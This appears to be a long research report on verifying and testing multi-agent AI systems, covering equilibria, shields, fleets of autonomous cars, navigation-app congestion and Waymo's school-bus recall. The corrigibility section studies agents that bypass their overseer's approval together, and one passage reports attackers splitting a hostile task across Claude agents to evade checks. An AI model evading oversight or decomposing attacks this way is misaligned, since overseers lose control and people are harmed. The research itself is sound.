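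*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a model checker that also handles probabilities and costs. An engineer can use it to check, for example, whether a coalition can ensure with 99% probability that a vehicle crosses within ten moves.

One of its case studies resembles the flooded queue in Anthropic's experiments. Several users want to send data over a shared channel, and simultaneous attempts are more likely to fail. After a failure, a user waits a random time before trying again. The tool can model the other users as opponents who try to cause collisions, which gives the first user a guaranteed minimum. That is too pessimistic if the others only want to send their own data. Under that assumption, the total time was lowest when users took turns, with the first user finishing soonest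 and the last waiting longest. A shared random signal that determined who went next gave everyone the same expected time and changed the total by less than 2%.

### What self-interested agents will do

Rational verification checks whether a property holds in the equilibria that self-interested agents could reach. It is a middle option between assuming that all agents cooperate and assuming that the others are hostile. One tool for it is the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). As *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) explains, the user supplies a model and writes each agent's goal and a claim about equilibrium behaviour in linear temporal logic (LTL). EVE can then check whether the game has an equilibrium, whether the claim holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in all of them. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) lists these three questions.

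The last two questions can have different answers. For example, the repeated game between the two grabbing agents has both a good equilibrium and a bad one. A designer who checks only whether a good equilibrium exists will find one, even though the agents may settle on the bad one.

Checking equilibria is much harder than ordinary model checking. With LTL goals and an LTL property, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n reflects the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Gutierrez and colleagues found that simpler goals and properties make it easier to determine whether a property holds in some equilibrium:

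| Agents' goals | Property | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete: moderate memory, but possibly exponential time |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Highest average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete: no fast general method known |

GR(1) is a part of LTL for statements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening too", such as "if the junction keeps clearing, each road keeps getting a turn". Many useful requirements have this form. But the results in the table assume that every agent sees everything that happens. Without that assumption, the general problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every case.

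Kwiatkowska and colleagues use an example of three cars at a junction to show how much the choice of equilibrium matters. Car 2's path crosses those of the other two. A car that proceeds safely gets 5 points and a car that yields gets −5, but all three get −10 if they all yield. A car that crashes loses 100 points if it had right of way and 1,000 if it should have yielded. In the equilibrium with the highest total score, cars 1 and 3 proceed while car 2 yields, for scores of 5, −5 and 5.

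The most equal equilibrium without a shared signal is far worse. The cars choose partly at random, and all three yield about 85% of the time, so each has an expected payoff between −9 and −10. With a shared signal that works like a traffic light, car 2 goes half the time and the other two go together the other half, so each car averages 0.

These answers depend on what the agents want. Suppose car 2's driver is reckless and would lose only 4.5 points in a three-car crash. Yielding would lose 5 points, so car 2 will no longer yield when the others proceed. In the equilibrium with the highest total, car 2 now goes first and the other two wait.

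A property can also pass the check for a useless reason. If a game has no equilibrium, every property holds in all of its equilibria, because there are none to contradict it. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives an example in which a system always receives 0 yet passes a check that it receives more than 1. This can happen when payoffs are averages and the analyst admits only equilibria that remain stable after every possible history, which rules out empty threats. Brice proposes examining the strategies closest to an equilibrium, which are those that minimize the most any agent could gain by deviating. In the example, the check then correctly gives 0.

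Checking for an ordinary equilibrium also covers only one agent changing its behaviour at a time, so it can miss collusion. For protocols between agents that don't trust one another, Brice analyses a stricter kind of equilibrium in which no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. Even then, an agent that misjudges its situation can break a property that holds in every equilibrium.

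Agents with neural networks add another difficulty. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two aircraft whose networks advise the pilots when to climb or descend. Altitude and speed vary continuously, so the model has infinitely many states. The researchers' prototype tools could compute equilibria when looking only a limited time ahead. The equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than strategies that treated the other aircraft as an opponent. With no time limit, some basic questions about such systems are undecidable.

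### Fairness that needs two runs

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so it can express a property like "no collision" but not counterfactual fairness. If a human-driven car waits 40 seconds at the junction, that run doesn't show how long it would have waited with an AI driver.

Computer scientists call a requirement that compares runs a hyperproperty. One way to check a hyperproperty is to give two copies of the model the same arrivals and random events, and change only the driver in one copy. The checker then searches for a pair of runs in which the car's waiting times differ. Using two copies squares the number of combinations, so the ten vehicles that had 10²⁰ combinations now have up to 10⁴⁰. If fairness concerns expected rewards, as in La Malfa and colleagues' definition, the checker also has to compare averages over all the random events.

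An auditor with a simulator can rerun the same morning's traffic with a different driver. An auditor with only traffic records from a real road has to compare similar cars and assume that they don't differ in some other way that matters.

### Blocking actions during operation

A shield is a program that checks an agent's chosen action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe. To build one, engineers treat the surroundings as an opponent and compute all the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The shield then blocks any action that would take the agent out of those states. The agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety guarantee depends on the shield and its model of the world.

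*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle late information. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second receives camera data half a second old. The car has moved 5 metres since then, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second may have moved up to 75 centimetres in any direction. The shield must allow only actions that are safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached. Cano Córdoba tested such shields in the Carla driving simulator, and compared a probabilistic version with automatic emergency braking in a simulated car park. The shields were workable in these simulations, which is encouraging, but the results provide little evidence of how often they would fail on real streets.

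When several agents have shields, preventing collisions may not be enough. If each vehicle's shield stops it from entering the junction while another vehicle might enter, two waiting vehicles could block each other forever. This would satisfy the first junction property but violate the second.

Shields can also enforce fairness between groups, because a program can count decisions as they happen. Suppose a lender will decide on ten applications, five from women and five from men, and the approval rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points. After nine decisions, the lender has approved four of five women and two of four men. If the lender then rejects the last man, the rates would be 80% and 40%, so the shield approves him instead, which raises the men's rate to 60% and meets the limit. However, an identical man who applied earlier might have been rejected.

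Cano Córdoba's fairness shields strictly enforce the limit over a fixed number of decisions while interfering as little as possible. Because the shields meet the limit by design, the experiments measured how much accuracy was lost through the interventions. They used four standard datasets covering subjects such as credit and reoffending. Cano Córdoba concludes that the method efficiently balances fairness against interference with the original decisions.

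Restarting the same shield each week doesn't guarantee fairness over a longer period, as a counterexample in Cano Córdoba's work shows. Suppose 80 women and 20 men apply for loans in the first week, and the lender approves 80% of each group. In the second week, 20 women and 80 men apply, and the lender approves 20% of each group. The approval rates are equal within each week, yet over the two weeks the lender approves 68% of the women and 32% of the men.

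### Testing with strangers and in whole teams

No formal model of language-model agents is small enough to search exhaustively, so developers have to run the agents and observe them. Simulation makes it practical to repeat these runs, but detecting rare failures still takes a great many. For example, if a traffic collision has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Developers who want to be 95% confident that the collision rate is below one in a million therefore need about 3 million runs without a collision. Even then, the result applies only to the traffic and the other agents in the simulator.

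Agents that have always worked together may rely on habits that outsiders don't share. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which players prepare meals together. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves did well with those copies but much worse with people. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, tests for this by placing trained agents with others they didn't meet in training. A developer of self-driving cars could do the same with other companies' software.

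The number of possible groups grows quickly, and 20 kinds of agent can form 1,140 groups of three. Hu, Dong and colleagues point out that order also matters, since a team may choose a different plan if agent A makes the first proposal instead of agent B. Counting every order gives 6,840 cases. Showing that each case fails less than 1% of the time would take 300 runs without a failure per case, or about 2 million runs in total.

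Testing a group's agents separately takes fewer resources but can miss what they do together. Anderson describes how hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had Claude break an attack into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. A test of any one subtask might have found nothing wrong. Hu, Dong and colleagues write that there is no common method for combining individual agents' scores into a team score. They cite evidence that adding more capable agents can make a team perform worse.

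Evaluators therefore need to test the whole team with the tools and permissions it will have in use, and score what it does as well as what its members write. Shen and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents is one example. The results for mixed Sol and Nano teams suggest that evaluators also need to repeat the test whenever someone replaces a model. Using a language model as the judge saves time, but Hu, Dong and colleagues warn that its scores can depend on how the instructions are worded. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill, and note that some oversight techniques rely on features of current models that later models may lack.

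### Agents that accept control alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

They start from a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain 10 points or lose 8. Acting is worth 1 point on average and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the true value would approve the gain and stop the loss, so waiting is worth 5 points on average. An agent with the same goal as the person will therefore wait, unless it expects the person to choose wrongly more than 44% of the time.

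Agrawal and colleagues find the exact threshold when the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent is corrigible when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where a larger β means that the person makes more mistakes. Greater uncertainty makes the agent more willing to wait, while greater confidence or a less reliable person makes it less willing.

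In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, and the total value is the average of the two campaigns' values, weighted by those shares. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would ask the manager if it were alone.

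The first number in each cell is agent 1's expected value, and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Unless agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 does better by launching. If agent 1 waited, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too, for the same reason. In the only equilibrium where neither agent chooses at random, both launch without permission. Both expect a worse result than if both had waited, and the manager has lost control. Interaction caused this failure, since either agent would have waited if the other had scrapped its campaign.

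The result doesn't depend on the agents being close to the threshold, as they are in this example (0.48 against 0.5). With the same budget split, it is an equilibrium for both agents to launch whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the corresponding negative amount.

Corrigibility carries over to groups of any size if the value of several actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. One agent's action then adds the same amount to each of another agent's options, so it doesn't change which option is best. A small bonus for acting together can break this. An agent that expects a gain of 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the threshold. But if another agent has already acted and acting together adds 0.15, the expected gain is 0.55, which is above the threshold, so the agent acts.

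The proof covers two agents and one overseer, who knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. The agents decide at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't learn. They want the same thing as the overseer and differ only in what they expect to happen, so the failure can occur without conflicting goals. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that letting the agents communicate or take turns deciding could make matters better or worse.

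Communication looks more promising in an example from an earlier version of the work by Agrawal and colleagues. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets 6 points if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, so the systems only need a reason to trust each other. In the advertising example, an agreement to wait wouldn't hold, because agent 1 would gain by breaking it.

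If one organisation controls the system through which all the agents act, a simpler remedy is to have that system reject any campaign the manager hasn't approved, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the agents' willingness to wait.

### Cheaper proofs and wrong models

AI made computer-checked proofs much easier to produce in 2026. For example, 1,000 agents reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such proofs could help with groups of agents because a proof can cover every state without checking each one. If a junction has n roads that take turns in a fixed order, skipping any that are empty, a vehicle at the front of its queue waits for at most n − 1 others before it crosses. This argument holds for any number of roads, while a model checker needs a new search for each number, and the search grows as roads are added.

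AI is therefore likely to reduce the work of verifying traffic rules, request quotas, permission systems and shields, all of which follow exact instructions. It can't remove the limits on rational verification, where some problems have no general solution. It will also help much less with verifying language-model agents, because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings and nobody has an exact definition of, say, dealing fairly with a competitor. Mathematicians knew exactly what Fermat's Last Theorem stated before they asked AI to prove it, but for a group of agents, people still have to decide which properties matter and describe the world in which those properties should hold.

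A correct proof offers no protection if that description is wrong. The junction model assumes that every vehicle that enters also leaves. If one breaks down in the middle, the others may wait forever. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the same point about an agent that learns what a person wants while helping them. The agent is corrigible if the two interact only once, the person is rational and giving feedback has no downside, but small changes to these assumptions can make it incorrigible.

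Engineers can use software to monitor for broken assumptions, such as when a vehicle stays in the junction too long, and to alert a person or stop the traffic. They can do this only for assumptions they know they have made. If the model contains no pedestrians, a child stepping into the road would not set off an alarm.

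## Driving: route choice and congestion

Millions of drivers follow navigation apps, which pick routes to get each driver to their destination quickly. Drivers can ignore the advice, so an app isn't fully an agent, but cars that follow it affect traffic much as self-routing cars would. In Pigou's two-road example, drivers delay only one another, but on real roads the quickest way round a jam may be a residential street, where the traffic also affects residents, who have no app routing cars in their interest.

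### Through-traffic on residential streets

Fremont, California, lies between Silicon Valley's offices and cheaper housing to the east. The City of Fremont's *Taming Traffic in Fremont*, a newsletter from about 2017, estimates that 40% of the cars on one part of Mission Boulevard, which runs beside the Interstate 680 freeway, were only passing through the city. When a sinkhole repair closed all but one lane of the freeway, navigation apps sent commuters into the city, and traffic jammed its southern half from early afternoon until late evening.

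The 40% can't be attributed to the apps alone, because the newsletter also blames winter storms that closed other roads and a region that was adding 50,000 jobs a year but only 5,000 homes. Better evidence comes from four neighbourhoods where the city made the shortcuts less attractive by banning certain turns at peak times. Follow-up studies found that cut-through traffic there fell by 70% to 90%. *Cut-Through Traffic Mitigation Research* (Ackermann, Solomon and Schiesel, 2020) reviews nine such programmes in the United States and reports that drivers who relied on apps more than on habit stayed away from Mission Boulevard once the apps stopped sending them there.

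Some of those drivers moved to other local streets as the apps adjusted, so the fall of 70% to 90% overstates the benefit to the city as a whole. The newsletter also credits a data-sharing partnership with Waze, one of the apps. But Ackermann and colleagues found that the partnership had done little and the apps changed their routes only when turn bans and slower traffic signals took effect. Those measures also lengthened residents' trips.

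Berkeley researchers cited in ABC7 News' *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic* said that cutting through on Mission Boulevard would have saved a commuter 10 minutes a decade earlier, before navigation apps, but now saved only about one. Pigou's model predicts this, because drivers keep joining a shortcut until it saves almost no time. The comparison isn't a clean test, since the region had grown and the city had deliberately lengthened red lights on the boulevard. Still, residents were putting up with the traffic so that each commuter could save about a minute.

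The commuters' saving shrank because their cars slowed each other down, whereas one car alone would have kept its 10 minutes. The harm to residents comes from the apps' objective, which leaves them out however many people use the apps. More users make that harm worse, turning a minor nuisance into a blocked street. Minimising total travel time wouldn't necessarily help residents either, as the example of the school on the wide road showed.

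Cities often can't tell how much cut-through traffic navigation apps cause. A spokesman for the Los Angeles transport department told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that such traffic was "definitely not new" and that he couldn't name any one reason for its increase. The town of Chevy Chase, Maryland, restricted cut-through traffic after a study in 2002, years before smartphone navigation. Waze told the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) that it spreads its users over several routes to avoid creating new jams.

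Tyrol, an Alpine region of Austria, bans drivers from leaving the main routes to avoid jams. Land Tirol's *Fernpassnews* (2026) reports that the bans kept 183,200 vehicles out of villages in two districts in a single winter. That figure covers everyone who tried to leave the main road, whether or not an app suggested it. Like Fremont, the regional government has found that closing one detour can open another and require a further ban. The Austrian Parliament (2026) describes a reform meant to make route planners take such bans into account.

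The evidence on safety is weaker. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news stories about harm from navigation technology. Congestion appeared in 34, heavy goods vehicles on unsuitable roads in 21, and accidents in nine. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that residents of a steep Los Angeles street blamed apps for accidents there. News stories and residents' complaints can show that a problem exists, but not how often apps cause crashes.

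The closest thing to a measurement is a figure that Schade and colleagues quote from *The Guardian*. For every mile a vehicle travels, a pedestrian is 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured on a minor road than on a major one. If that holds for diverted cars, sending them through side streets raises the danger to pedestrians even when the route is the same length and everyone drives normally. The side-street route would have to be about 15% shorter to cancel the added risk.

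### A field experiment and a simulation

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in 10 US cities in which Google tested whether routing each driver separately causes avoidable delay. Google chose roughly 100 often-congested stretches of road in each city. On some days, it added a penalty to those stretches in its Google Maps routing program, so that the program was more likely to choose other routes with similar travel times and road types. On other days, it left the program unchanged.

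It changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by a median estimate of about 2% on the chosen stretches and 0.35% on all affected roads, including those that received the extra cars. A 0.35% increase saves about six seconds on a 30-minute trip made entirely on affected roads.

The experiment compared days within the same city, so a growing population can't explain the result. It shows that some of the delay left by ordinary routing could be removed without making almost anyone worse off. But Google ran the test on its own product, and measured speed and fuel use rather than noise or danger on the roads that received the diverted cars. The result also doesn't show whether traffic would be better or worse without routing apps.

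That comparison needs a simulation. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the app's users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time during the pandemic, when traffic was lighter. The figure covers the users' own trips, so it doesn't include any delay they caused others.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They got routes from real services, including Google Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers who followed them from 0% to 100%. At full adoption, drivers used up to 14% fewer road segments than when nobody followed the routes.

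The effect on carbon dioxide emissions depended on the city and the service. In heavy traffic, full adoption of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% in Milan, while full adoption of Bing Maps raised them by about 9% in Rome. A TomTom setting designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when everyone takes it.

The simulated traffic moved towards main roads rather than side streets. In Florence, highways and major arterial roads accounted for 18% of emissions with no adoption of navigation apps and 36% with full adoption. Apps may well concentrate traffic on main roads on an ordinary morning and send it through neighbourhoods when a main road is blocked, which would reconcile this result with the complaints from Fremont. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes in typical conditions and excluded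 accidents and roadworks, while Fremont's worst day came when a repair closed most of a freeway.

### Cars that learn their routes together

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), from Jagiellonian University in Kraków, simulates a further step, in which autonomous cars learn by trial and reward which route to take. It begins with a very simple case. Every day, 22 drivers choose between a short road and a longer one, and traffic on the short road must give way where the two meet.

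The drivers can settle into either of two equilibria. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if they all take the short road and 65.9 seconds if they all take the long one. In the slower equilibrium, no driver gains by switching alone to the short road, because that driver would have to give way to all the others.

The researchers then replaced some drivers with autonomous cars that differed only in how they chose a road. A single autonomous car quickly learned to do what the others did. When 10 learned at once, five of the seven standard algorithms had still not settled after 8,000 simulated days, and their cars kept choosing each road about half the time. The average trip for all 22 vehicles rose from its level at the good equilibrium to between 67 and 72 seconds, an increase of 26% to 35%. With the two algorithms that did settle, it came back down to 54.0 and 57.4 seconds.

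Interaction between the cars caused the failure, since a single car learned the same task without trouble. Each car's reward for a road depends on which roads the other nine try that day, so what it learned the day before may no longer be correct. Problems appeared with as few as four autonomous cars.

The human drivers didn't always lose time. When the simulation started from the bad equilibrium, the 12 remaining humans averaged about 61 seconds with the unsettled algorithms, slightly less than the 62.5 they averaged when every car stuck to the long road. The delays fell mostly on the autonomous cars, which averaged 78 to 84 seconds. But when the researchers let humans sometimes change roads, even the two successful algorithms, starting from the good equilibrium, ended at about 70 and 72 seconds, worse than either equilibrium.

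The paper argues for caution, and its example suits that argument. The result is a warning about one way of training a fleet, which is to let cars learn from scratch on public streets. No company has to train cars this way, and a car that copied experienced drivers would have done well in the paper's example.

### Selfish, altruistic and malicious fleets

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou et al., 2025) used a larger network and varied the autonomous cars' goals. Its simulator, PARCOUR, simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with three possible routes for each trip. After 1,000 simulated days, autonomous cars replaced 377 of the drivers. The cars trained for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers' habits stayed fixed, and then both groups learned for another 2,000 days.

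The table gives the change in average travel time from the days when everyone was human. A minus sign means shorter trips.

| Fleet | What the cars were rewarded for | Autonomous cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Short trips for themselves | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Collaborative | Short trips for themselves and their fleet | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Competitive | Short trips for themselves, long ones for humans | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
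| Social | Short trips for themselves and everyone | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Altruistic | Short trips for everyone | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | Long trips for humans | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

The first four fleets had very different aims but produced nearly the same traffic. They crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The altruistic fleet aimed only to shorten the average trip, but it made the average trip longer and served its own passengers very badly.

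The credit assignment problem is a likely reason, since one car's choice hardly changes an average taken over hundreds of trips. In the competitive and social fleets, the car's own travel time gave a much clearer signal and would have dominated what it learned. If so, the results show that a car needs a signal that reflects how much of everyone's delay it caused, not that altruism is bad for traffic.

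### Charging each car for its own delay

Psarou and colleagues supplied that information in October 2026, using the reward described earlier, which subtracts β times the delay a car causes others. They measured that delay by rerunning a day without the car, while every other car kept its route.

The researchers used the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. Each driver had four possible routes. Human drivers learned which routes to choose over 300 days. Autonomous cars then replaced some of them, while the rest kept choosing routes with the probabilities they had learned. The autonomous cars trained for 10,000 days, and the researchers measured the results over another 100 days.

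In both towns, selfish autonomous cars shortened their own trips and lengthened those of human drivers. These are the results for Ingolstadt when 40% of the vehicles, about 414, were autonomous:

| Which autonomous cars counted the delay they caused (β = 0.1) | Human drivers | Autonomous cars | Everyone | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all selfish) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% | 0 |
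| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% | 4.14 million |
| The 40% with most influence | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% | 2.46 million |
| The 10% with most influence | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% | 1.22 million |
| A random 10% | +1.60% | −3.75% | −0.54% | 0.42 million |

Even the selfish fleet shortened the average trip across all vehicles, but it harmed human drivers by making their trips longer. If trips in the two groups are about equally long, the autonomous cars saved roughly one and a half times as much time as the human drivers lost. The autonomous cars' owners could have compensated the human drivers and still come out ahead, but nothing in the simulation made them do so.

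The social reward cut the humans' loss from 1.7% to 1.1% without slowing the autonomous cars, even though it trains each car to accept some delay for the sake of others. Psarou and colleagues don't test why, but arithmetic suggests a reason. With β at 0.1, a car will accept up to 6 extra seconds to save others a minute in total. If the others are a typical mix, 40% of that minute, or 24 seconds, goes to fellow autonomous cars, so each car gives up less time than it gains from the rest of its fleet. Psarou and colleagues report that the autonomous cars' gain appeared consistently, but it was only 0.05 percentage points, while results varied by about 0.7 points between three repetitions. The safer conclusion is that the autonomous cars lost nothing.

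Raising β to 0.2 reduced the humans' loss by only another 0.1 points, while the autonomous cars' gain shrank by 1.3 points. The overall improvement fell to about 0.4%, slightly less than with a selfish fleet. This is harder to explain, because at 0.2 a car gives up at most 12 seconds for each minute it saves others. That is less than the 24 seconds its fleet receives, so both the fleet and the total should have gained.

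The fault probably lies in the learning, though no experiment has isolated it. Each car's effect is calculated with all other routes held fixed, so if dozens of cars leave a crowded road at once, each expecting to relieve it, they may crowd the next one. The calculated effect also adds up small changes in more than a thousand trips, so it is noisier than a car's own travel time, and a larger β gives that noise more weight. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central planner instead of separate learners and also found that moderate regard for the social good was enough to save significant travel time.

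To reduce the number of extra simulations, the researchers ranked cars by how much each one's route affected total travel time, and applied the social reward only to the highest-ranked cars. Applying it to the top 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. The ranking itself used 800,000 simulations, so the net reduction was about 40%.

Selecting cars this way raises a fairness problem within the fleet. When only the 10% of cars with the most influence took into account the delay they caused, their trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. Some of the gap may come from where the influential cars were travelling. Even so, a passenger might reasonably object to being given a slower trip because an algorithm selected their car for its influence.

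### Smoothing stop-and-go traffic

Autonomous cars also affect traffic by how they drive, whichever road they take. In dense traffic, one driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and a driver several cars back has to stop. The stop then travels backwards along the road as a wave. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues produced such waves with 22 cars on a circular track in Japan. The drivers were trying to keep a steady speed, and the track had no obstacles or junctions, but their reactions to one another still caused a jam.

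In an experiment published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues put one automated car on a similar track in Arizona with about 20 human drivers. The car held a speed close to the group's average and let a gap open in front so it could absorb a slowdown without braking hard, and the stop-and-go waves died down. In the best case, fuel use fell by about 40% and the number of cars passing a given point rose by about 15%.

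A circular track with one lane is an easy setting because drivers can't overtake or move into the gap. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of US universities and companies, tried the idea on a motorway near Nashville with 100 specially controlled cars in the morning rush. Fuel savings in the team's simulations had reached about 20% in heavy congestion with fewer than 5% of vehicles automated. On the motorway, the researchers estimated savings of 15% to 20% in the traffic around the controlled cars. That estimate is less certain than the track result because motorway traffic varies from minute to minute for many other reasons.

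These experiments are good evidence that a few automated cars can help everyone around them. They don't contradict the routing simulations, because steady driving and route choice create different externalities. Driving steadily saves fuel for the car's own passenger and for the drivers behind it, so pursuing the local objective also helps others. But if the same car takes the fastest road, it uses space that others want, and it could still cut through a residential street while driving smoothly.

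### Can a simulated 1.7% tell us about a real city?

A 1.7% increase adds about 20 seconds to a 20-minute trip, and the social reward removes about 7 of those seconds. Few drivers would notice either change. The delay could still matter across a city, but effects this small could easily come from how the researchers built the model.

The estimated harm to human drivers varied little across the three repetitions in Ingolstadt, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. This measures the variation between runs of the same model, but not any errors the runs share, such as in how the simulator models merging or in the assumption that people make the same trips at the same time every day. Real commuters might travel more if autonomous cars made trips quicker, and the extra traffic could outweigh a gain of half a percent.

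Holding the human drivers' choices fixed is another large assumption. When Akman and colleagues let humans go on learning, selfish cars still lengthened the humans' trips by 0.7%, which suggests that the harm can persist after people adapt. In the 22-car example, adaptation turned a good outcome into a bad one. Selfish fleets gained by making other drivers worse off in Csömör, Ingolstadt and Provins, but one research group produced all three results with the same traffic simulator, so they aren't independent confirmation.

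The simulations therefore support the claim that a large fleet can improve average travel times while making human drivers' trips longer, but not a forecast that those trips will take 1.7% longer in a particular city. Google detected a change of 0.35% in real traffic by alternating between two routing methods for six months. To measure a large autonomous fleet's effect, a city could ask its operator to run a similar experiment and publish the results for other road users.

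Travel times alone would still miss much of what people in Fremont complained about. A few hundred extra cars on one street can keep residents from leaving their driveways while barely changing the citywide average travel time. A useful trial would also count cars on residential streets and outside schools.

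## Driving: robotaxi fleets on city streets

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. They operate in several American cities, so the evidence about them includes police citations, ambulance delays and injuries as well as simulations. Most of this evidence concerns two companies, Waymo and Cruise. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in early 2026. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

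The cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software and depend on the same remote staff. A mistake that one car makes is therefore likely to recur in the others, as with copies of one language model. But cars can repeat a mistake without affecting one another, so a large number of failures doesn't by itself show that the cars are interacting.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In 2025 a news report showed a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation that October. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes how the car came out of a side street, passed close to students getting off, turned left across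 the front of the bus and drove on. The school district in Austin, Texas, separately documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly, then drove off while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This did no harm until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

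Before the fix, the software ranked "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus". Both rules were sensible, but their order was wrong, which is the kind of error that Censi and colleagues' rulebooks are meant to expose. Interaction between robotaxis didn't cause the mistake, since a single Waymo car meeting a bus with a human driver could have made it, and having thousands of cars only meant that it happened at more bus stops.

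Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin district said five incidents in November came after Waymo had told it about software updates. The district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law.

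On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus, this time because of a remote worker's error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been right to stop, but a human check meant to make it safer led it to proceed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. That fits Waymo's view that human drivers set a low standard here, but one incident can't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers do better on average.

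NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and why incidents had continued. Claims Journal puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after the fix.

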